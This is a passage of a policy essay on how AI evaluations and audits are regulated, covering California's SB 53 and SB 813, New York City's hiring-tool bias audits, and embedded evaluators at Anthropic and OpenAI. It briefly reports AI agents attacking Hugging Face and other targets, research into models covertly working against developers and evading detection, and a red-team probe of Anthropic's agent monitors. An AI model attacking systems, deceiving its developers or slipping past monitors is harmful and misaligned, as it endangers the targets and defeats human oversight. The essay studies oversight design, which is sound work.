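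*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. The law lets developers design their own practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking it. On this view, the law deliberately prescribes no test, because the disclosures should help later legislators choose better tests.

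The plan needs information about outcomes as well as tests. The legislature's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by developers. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether the serious incidents of 2026, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, met the law's threshold for reporting. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what outsiders know about these incidents. If incidents like these go unreported, nobody outside the companies can tell which evaluations failed to predict them.

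The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires the yearly audit described earlier and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

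### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Under an early draft of California's SB 813, private organisations would have certified AI systems, and certification might have protected developers from liability in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's bill-tracker summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates even if the certifiers' methods predicted nothing.

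The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the shield. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to the court, and the injured person can reply that the audit was careless or did not test for the harm in question. Developers do not have to commission an audit, and Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

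A less noticed change bears more directly on accuracy. In an earlier draft described by the California Assembly, a "covered audit" examined an AI system or model itself, either for compliance with state law or against an "advanced safety standard". Under the signed law, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The focus of the audit moved from the model towards the organisation around it, much as Power's theory predicts. The change doesn't forbid testing, and auditors still need expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems to gain official status.

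That official status is designation as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. They must also employ qualified people, manage conflicts of interest, stay independent of the companies they assess and refuse payment that depends on the result. These rules protect well against a corrupt auditor but much less against an honest one whose tests don't work, because the law doesn't require applicants to show that their methods have predicted anything.

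Designated organisations must report to the state every year on their standards and methods, their funding and governance, and changes to their applications. They don't have to report how many of the systems they assessed favourably later caused harm. The state can suspend an organisation for lapses such as poor documentation, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity. A long run of wrong verdicts might count as conduct that calls its competence into question, but only if someone had compiled a record of them.

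The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not perform covered audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A 2025 draft summarised by the California Senate would have required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices". On Edelman's account, wording like this turns companies' habits into law. An auditor with a new, more accurate method would have had to argue that it was already generally accepted.

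OpenAI supported both laws even though the signed SB 813 has no liability shield. That is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that companies want evaluation only as protection from lawsuits, but it is weak because supporting a voluntary scheme is easy and helps a company's reputation. Developers' next steps will be more informative. If few hire auditors in California, where audits are voluntary and bring only modest protection, while everyone covered by the Illinois law complies, legal pressure will look like the main reason for adoption. If many hire auditors in California, customers' demands or a wish for accurate information may be part of the reason.

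### The expert group's proposals

Newsom also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that Newsom did this after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. The group included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House's science office.

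The state published the resulting report on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that independent testing and verification be compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Johnson says the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

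These proposals would go much further than SB 813, but they have the same main gap. State standards would stop companies from choosing easy tests for themselves. They would not make the state's tests accurate unless somebody compared the results with later behaviour. The governor's list of proposals mentions neither such a comparison nor embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's.

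Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, and to report critical incidents within 24 hours. State officials could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer could not pick the most agreeable one, and faster reporting would make it easier to compare assessments with outcomes. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

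### A secret framework in Washington

The White House worked out a voluntary evaluation process with AI companies in August 2026. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of its details are confidential. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested information about the process, sued for it, and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) argues in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that a framework for judging which models can be released amounts to regulation, even though the president says he opposes regulating AI.

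Secrecy fits poorly with the idea that governments always choose evaluations that outsiders can easily read. It can be justified, since developers could train their models on published test questions, and some tests involve information about weapons. But it also protects officials from blame, because outsiders can't compare an unpublished verdict with what the model later did. The government could publish its error rates without revealing the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening Executive Order 14409, similarly objects to relying on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

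### The texts compared

| Text | Methods specified | Evidence of prediction required? | Legal benefit | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance | No | Presumption of conformity for following harmonised standards | Yes, if the system fails its conformity assessment |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | The same presumption, where harmonised standards exist | Not directly; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later |
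| EU code of practice | Developer's choice from many methods, plus an estimate of when it will exceed its highest risk tier so far | Partly: external validity, which documents can show | An accepted but not conclusive way to show compliance | Yes, under the developer's own criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments; the company chooses its tests | Only a general demand for valid results | None by itself | Only under the company's own rules |
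| NIST framework | Testing of the organisation's choice | Recommends checking that metrics work | None by itself | Recommends a decision on whether to proceed |
| Texas's AI law | Red-teaming and other testing, or internal review under a recognised framework | No | Defence against the attorney general's action if the company finds the violation | No |
| SB 53 | Developer's choice, which it must describe | No | No general defence | Only if the developer's published framework rules out release |
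| SB 813 | Auditor's choice, which it must describe | No | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | No |
| AB 1405 | Covered audits by registered auditors | No | Auditors may perform covered audits only if registered | No |
| White House framework | Mostly secret | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### From statute to choice of method

A legislature gives companies a general duty to take reasonable care or manage risk, then attaches a legal benefit to something a court can recognise, such as a standard, an audit or a named framework. A company's lawyers can list the documents that would qualify the company for that benefit, though they can't tell engineers which test best predicts harm. Managers then schedule the evaluations that produce those documents, and large customers may ask their suppliers for the same ones. When officials later look for good practice to write into a standard,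 these evaluations are already widely used. Under SB 813, the agency in charge must consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with them to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability".

A hypothetical example shows how this can push out a more accurate test. A developer expects a 2% chance that its model will cause an accident with damages of $500 million, and a 60% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit. Its expected legal cost is

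0.02 × 0.6 × $500 million = $6 million

A recognised audit doesn't make the model any safer, but it reduces the chance of losing the lawsuit to 40% and the expected cost to $4 million. A more accurate test with no legal standing finds faults that engineers can fix, which reduces the chance of an accident to 1.5% and the expected cost to $4.5 million. A company that could afford only one would choose the audit.

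A company that could afford both might still skip the test. Its expected cost is $4 million with the audit alone and 0.015 × 0.4 × $500 million = $3 million with both, so the test saves it $1 million, compared with $1.5 million if it had no audit. If the test costs $1.2 million, the company would buy it only if it lacked the audit's legal protection. Yet the test would prevent $2.5 million of expected damage, so the public would be better off if the company ran it.

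Courts can reduce this effect by looking at an audit's quality. If judges gave credit only for methods with a good record, the accurate test would lower both the chance of an accident and the chance of losing in court. Used alone, it would then have an expected cost of $3 million, which is lower than the audit's. The wording of SB 813 allows a court to consider an audit's quality, whereas a conclusive shield from liability would not. The example also leaves out lost customers and managers' own wish to avoid an accident, both of which favour the accurate test.

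The texts show that companies have this incentive, but not how often they act on it. Evidence of that would have to come from lawyers' advice and from changes in testing after a law took effect. For example, if Texas companies expanded their red-teaming after the law passed but developers with no business there did not, the defence would be a likely cause.

### Why legislators chose procedures

The drafters of these texts can fairly reply that a law must tell people in advance what they have to do, and that a judge must be able to decide whether they did it. A court can readily establish whether a company ran a test, kept the records and hired an independent auditor, but not whether a test would have predicted an accident that never happened. A vague duty to use "accurate" methods could leave honest companies unsure how to comply and let aggressive ones dispute its meaning for years.

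The drafters also had no validated methods to specify, so writing a particular benchmark into law in 2024 would probably have been a mistake. The EU adopted the AI Act that year, and the code of practice and SB 53 followed in 2025. OpenAI's comparison of two safety tests came only in July 2026. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still describes it as "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

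This reply explains why the laws don't prescribe an accurate test, but not why they don't make companies find out how accurate their tests are. A law could require a developer to record, before release, how often it expects each common kind of misbehaviour to occur, and to publish the actual rate six months later. The developer could use any method, and a court could check both figures without understanding it. Over time, the record would show which methods deserved legal credit. Williams and colleagues did something close to this voluntarily.

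American public law offers partial precedents. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, note that federal agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment in conditions that reflect real use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A 2025 memo on buying AI calls for plans that define measurable outcomes and have government staff monitor a supplier's performance. Ho and colleagues argue that existing laws on performance measurement, evidence and procurement already give agencies the authority to go further by running pilot studies and randomised trials.

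A buyer can easily give up the chance to evaluate an AI product. A leading law school nearly signed a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the product, even though its staff included experts on AI governance. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. A federal agency would have had clearer grounds to refuse, because its contracts must not prevent it from carrying out the required tests.

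These precedents work best where mistakes are frequent and visible. An agency can count how often an AI system wrongly rejects a benefit claim and compare the figure with what the supplier promised. A catastrophe expected once in a thousand releases is too rare to check this way, so the law may have to rely on documented reasoning, independent access and the power to intervene. For more common harms, the California agency responsible for SB 813 could ask auditors to show in their applications how their past verdicts compared with what the systems later did. It has until January 2028 to decide what those applications must include.

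## What happened when New York City required bias audits

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It has produced more than three years of evidence about how companies and officials respond to compulsory AI audits. Illinois, by comparison, won't require its first audits of frontier AI developers until 2028.

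### What employers must do

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies entirely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

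Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, but the duty falls on the employer because a city has little power over a vendor based elsewhere. Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer can post alarming results and keep using the tool without violating it, but may then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool puts through 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The women's impact ratio is

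0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

American employers usually compare this figure with 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines. A lower ratio can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove discrimination. Auditors make the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would score close to 1, given enough applicants, and would be useless. The federal guidelines address this by explaining how employers can show that a test with an unequal effect is still related to the job, as the National Law Review describes. New York adopted the ratio calculation but not the step of showing that the test is related to the job.

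The figure may also describe other employers' applicants. The final rules let employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data, as long as each contributes its own, although the research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, took the law to be about how tools treat "the actual population of job seekers". Suppose one employer's tool advances 60 of 100 men and only 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5, while the other employers in the pool advance 540 of 900 men and 510 of 900 women. The combined rates are 60% and 54%, so the first employer can post a ratio of 0.9.

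Small samples also make the ratios unreliable. If a tool puts through 6 of 10 men, the women's ratio is 0.83 when it puts through 5 of 10 women and 0.67 when it puts through 4, so one applicant can move an employer across the 0.8 line. To account for this, the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that employers had left out a fifth of all ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

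### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

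The figures don't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool, may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it decided not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach because they don't know whether the law covers the employer. Two employers can use identical software, but only one may need an audit because it gives the software more weight than any other factor in its decisions.

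When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Nobody outside those companies could check whether that was true. In Edelman's account of civil rights law, employers gave a vague statute its meaning through the procedures they adopted. Employers in New York also shaped what the law meant in practice, largely by deciding that it didn't cover them.

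The law affected at least one company, which said it used the hiring tools the law covers elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether that made its hiring fairer is unknown, because no law requires an audit of the human reviewers.

The study has limits. The students looked mainly at employers that hire Cornell graduates, so they saw little of the market for lower-paid work. They could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and they searched within months of the law taking effect, when auditing hiring tools was a new trade.

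### Why the published results looked good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one low ratio is enough for a tool to violate the rule. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 per report, so the nine low ones could belong to anywhere from one tool to nine.

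The auditors gave more direct evidence of selective publication. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in the city, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

Employers had a financial reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose an employer that posts nothing has a 1% chance of paying that yearly maximum, which makes its expected fine $5,475. If posting a ratio of 0.7 would raise its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination suit by one percentage point, posting would cost it $10,000 on average, more than the expected fine.

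The audit gave employers very little of the legal protection that supposedly attracts institutions to audits. Unlike Texas's AI law and California's SB 813, Local Law 144 gave employers that published an audit no help in court. Employers with a good result, a ratio above 0.8, could still be sued.

### What a published audit leaves out

The New York reports typically named the auditor, the employer and the vendor, then presented tables with little explanation. The law doesn't require a report to state that a lower ratio is worse. Auditors usually had no direct access to the vendor's model or its training data.

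Published evaluations of other AI systems have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., April 2025) examined a range of evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the kind of access they had to the model. It proposes that each audit come with a card covering who carried it out, its scope and methods, the auditors' access and resources, the safeguards on the process, and how others can review the work. A card would help readers judge an audit that an employer has posted, but it wouldn't make employers publish the audits they withhold.

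### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced its bias audit law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

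The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. It therefore checked the employers most visibly trying to comply and learned nothing about the rest. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but it received only two about hiring tools in the whole period (Hoodline, 2026). One reason is that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A real applicant would also have needed to suspect that a program covered by the law had rejected them.

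Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department, which she then led, was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first".

After the Comptroller's review, the department fully accepted 10 of 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, look for violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate those the state had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although the work it declined was the most likely to produce such evidence. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

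### What changed in 2026

Lack of resources became a weaker excuse in 2026. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In May, Levine told the Council that the department could now employ 561 people, the most in its history, though only 409 worked there (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026).

There is less sign of change for Local Law 144 itself. In his testimony in March and May, Levine described lawsuits and settlements over delivery workers' pay, fast-food workers' schedules and misleading advertising, but never mentioned the hiring law. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised firms to inventory their automated hiring tools. A law firm has an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but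 the department does have new staff and a new budget.

Levine may also doubt that such laws work. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), he rejected the idea that "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" can correct large imbalances of power, and praised simple rules such as a minimum pay rate. He was talking mainly about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, but Local Law 144 also depends on disclosure.

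The New York City Council has mostly proposed further study and oversight. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees but does not change Local Law 144. A separate bill would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers may now worry less about federal investigators reading their audits. But publishing a low ratio remains risky, because a change to New York State law may bring more claims over unequal effects, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

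### Audits for show, or a weak law

One reading of this history is that the city wanted the appearance of oversight. It required a figure that is easy to publish, didn't ask whether the audits changed anyone's hiring, and accepted most of the posted reports without a close look. That is roughly what Power's theory of auditing predicts. The law has also kept its prestige. In September 2026, nine months after the Comptroller's criticism, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* introduced it as "first-in-the-nation".

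The other reading is that the city meant the law to work but drafted it badly and gave it to a department without the money or expertise to enforce it. This explains the employers' behaviour better. Companies that wanted audits for show would have published them, but 391 employers published only 18 reports. Employers had wide discretion over whether the law applied, little chance of a fine, and a good reason to keep bad results private. Those conditions are enough to explain the low number, even if nobody wanted audits for show.

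The department's conduct is harder to classify. Its early failures fit the weak-law reading, since it had no specialists. But it still refused to look for violations after the state had shown it how many it was missing. That looks more like the organisations Meyer and Rowan described, which avoid inspecting their own results. If the department still waits for complaints once it has filled the new posts, that would suggest, though not prove, that money was not the main obstacle. Levine could reply that recovering unpaid wages does more for workers than checking impact ratios, and he might be right.

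Changing the law would provide better evidence of whether its drafting was the problem. Wright and colleagues recommend that it cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and that employers post their reports in a common repository. If employers then replaced tools with low ratios, the drafting was the original problem. If they filed the reports and kept using the same tools, the audits would be for show even under a better law. Investigators could also ask what employers did after the audits they never published. An employer that dropped a biased tool after such an audit had used the audit to make a decision, which is a higher level of adoption than posting the report and ignoring it.

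A repository would also let anyone measure the audits' accuracy. Employers must repeat the audits every year, so people could compare one year's ratio with the next to see how well an audit predicts a tool's later behaviour. Without a repository, it is impractical to do this across employers.

### Hiring tools and frontier models

Null compliance should be less of a problem for audits of frontier models. There are only a few frontier developers, they are well known, and a law can define them by their spending or computing power. People would notice if one of them failed to publish a required audit. A lack of incident reports can still be hard to interpret, because it is unclear which incidents California requires developers to report.

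A frontier developer also controls its own model and can give an auditor access to it, whereas an employer in New York usually can't do the same with a vendor's software. Hiring tools are much easier to measure, though, because they sort large numbers of applicants and an auditor can count who gets through. The worst harms from frontier models may never appear in a test.

Of the problems in New York, employers' incentive to hide bad results probably applies most directly to AI developers. A developer that publishes a damaging audit gives evidence to anyone who later sues it, just as an employer does. New York relied on employers to publish their audit results and barely checked whether they had.

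## How outside evaluators of frontier AI were chosen in 2026

New York's employers hired their own auditors, and hardly anyone outside asked who those auditors were. When frontier developers began inviting in outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, people argued publicly about who should be chosen. That argument is useful evidence about reputational safety because people had to say why they trusted one evaluator over another, and they could have cited a record of correct findings.

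OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In response, Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

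### The objections to METR

Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Several of the complaints concerned METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left for METR. Critics also disliked some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

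METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others said that people from the laboratories are well suited to judging models, and that AI research has always been a small community. For example, one of the writers of *Trust but Verify*, the report on California's frontier AI law, has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

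According to its donation page, METR does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction. It can afford to refuse them, since METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR also needs the companies' models, and it acknowledges that developers have supplied it with access and with tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. Rules about donations can't remove that dependence, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to take part in the next one.

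In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR reduces conflicts where it can and publishes the rest so that readers can allow for them, but the conflicted people may still do the work.

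None of these objections cites a mistake by METR. METR's reply to Axios didn't cite any of its successes either, though it had some. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. People may have discussed METR's record elsewhere, but the arguments reported in this one news story, made while the White House and the industry were deciding whom to trust, were about money, marriage, friendship and ideology.

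### The alternatives

Curi's article mentions several other candidates, including Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their replies to prompts vary. His complaint comes closest to an argument from accuracy, because a test that ignores variation can easily miss an occasional failure. But it is not evidence that Booz Allen's own tests predict better.

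A former adviser to President Trump proposed John Carmack, a programmer famous for his work on video games, as an outside evaluator. Hanson's theory would predict this choice, since Carmack has great prestige among programmers but did not earn it by evaluating AI models. An official who appointed him could easily defend the decision, whatever Carmack found.

Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and would look hard for faults, but they would gain by exaggerating any they found. Each laboratory would also have to open its systems to its competitors.

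A White House official preferred to let the companies reach a consensus, telling Axios that "these people are not 12-year-olds". The Cato Institute objects that under the government's own secret framework, nobody outside knows who the evaluators are or whether they are capable. Keeping the names secret lets officials avoid an argument over the evaluators' ties, though the evaluators may still have them.

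The developers ultimately chose their own outside evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has also begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they assess, yet it pays Accenture for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the people running the project may still want the contract renewed.

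Developers can also turn an evaluator away. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. This counts somewhat against the claim that developers mainly want respectable evaluators, since few have better standing than a government institute. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid bad findings, or it may simply have disagreed with the institute over terms. By December, Anthropic described its work with the institute as continuing.

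### The terms of access

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the broadest of those announced. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

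The company compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The working conditions are similar, but a bank, unlike the company, can't remove its examiners.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

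| Agreement | What the outsiders examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the employees they may talk to freely |
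| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers this one run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no published results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

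Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether AI systems deceive their developers, agreed to detailed rules on evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

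Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges how far the agreement falls short of giving Transluce an employee's access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests were refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce may see a model at that stage, but only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will read its findings.

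Critics said this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Her objection is about accuracy, because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

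Evaluators have started to write their own standards. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Brundage and colleagues had earlier proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a short audit of one system to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Both can help readers see how much an evaluator could find out, though an evaluator could meet every condition and still reach the wrong conclusion.

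The word "assessor" also covers different relationships. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's project is much closer to what critics of AI evaluation have asked for, since it checks how well OpenAI's tests work. If Transluce reports how often those tests miss deception in released models, outsiders will have a measure of accuracy that OpenAI did not produce.

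### What METR found at Anthropic

The first major results of this closer access came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the increase came from using AI to do the research.

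In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version, which gave a slightly different impression. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

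In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR, whose staff have friends at Anthropic, had publicly disagreed with the company on a matter important to it.

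Outsiders can't tell whether METR was right to disagree. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing details could help other developers advance faster. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

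Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a good investigation from a bad one, and AI companies could get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She wants reports detailed enough that outside scientists have to trust the evaluators' honesty but not their judgement. METR came closer to this in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

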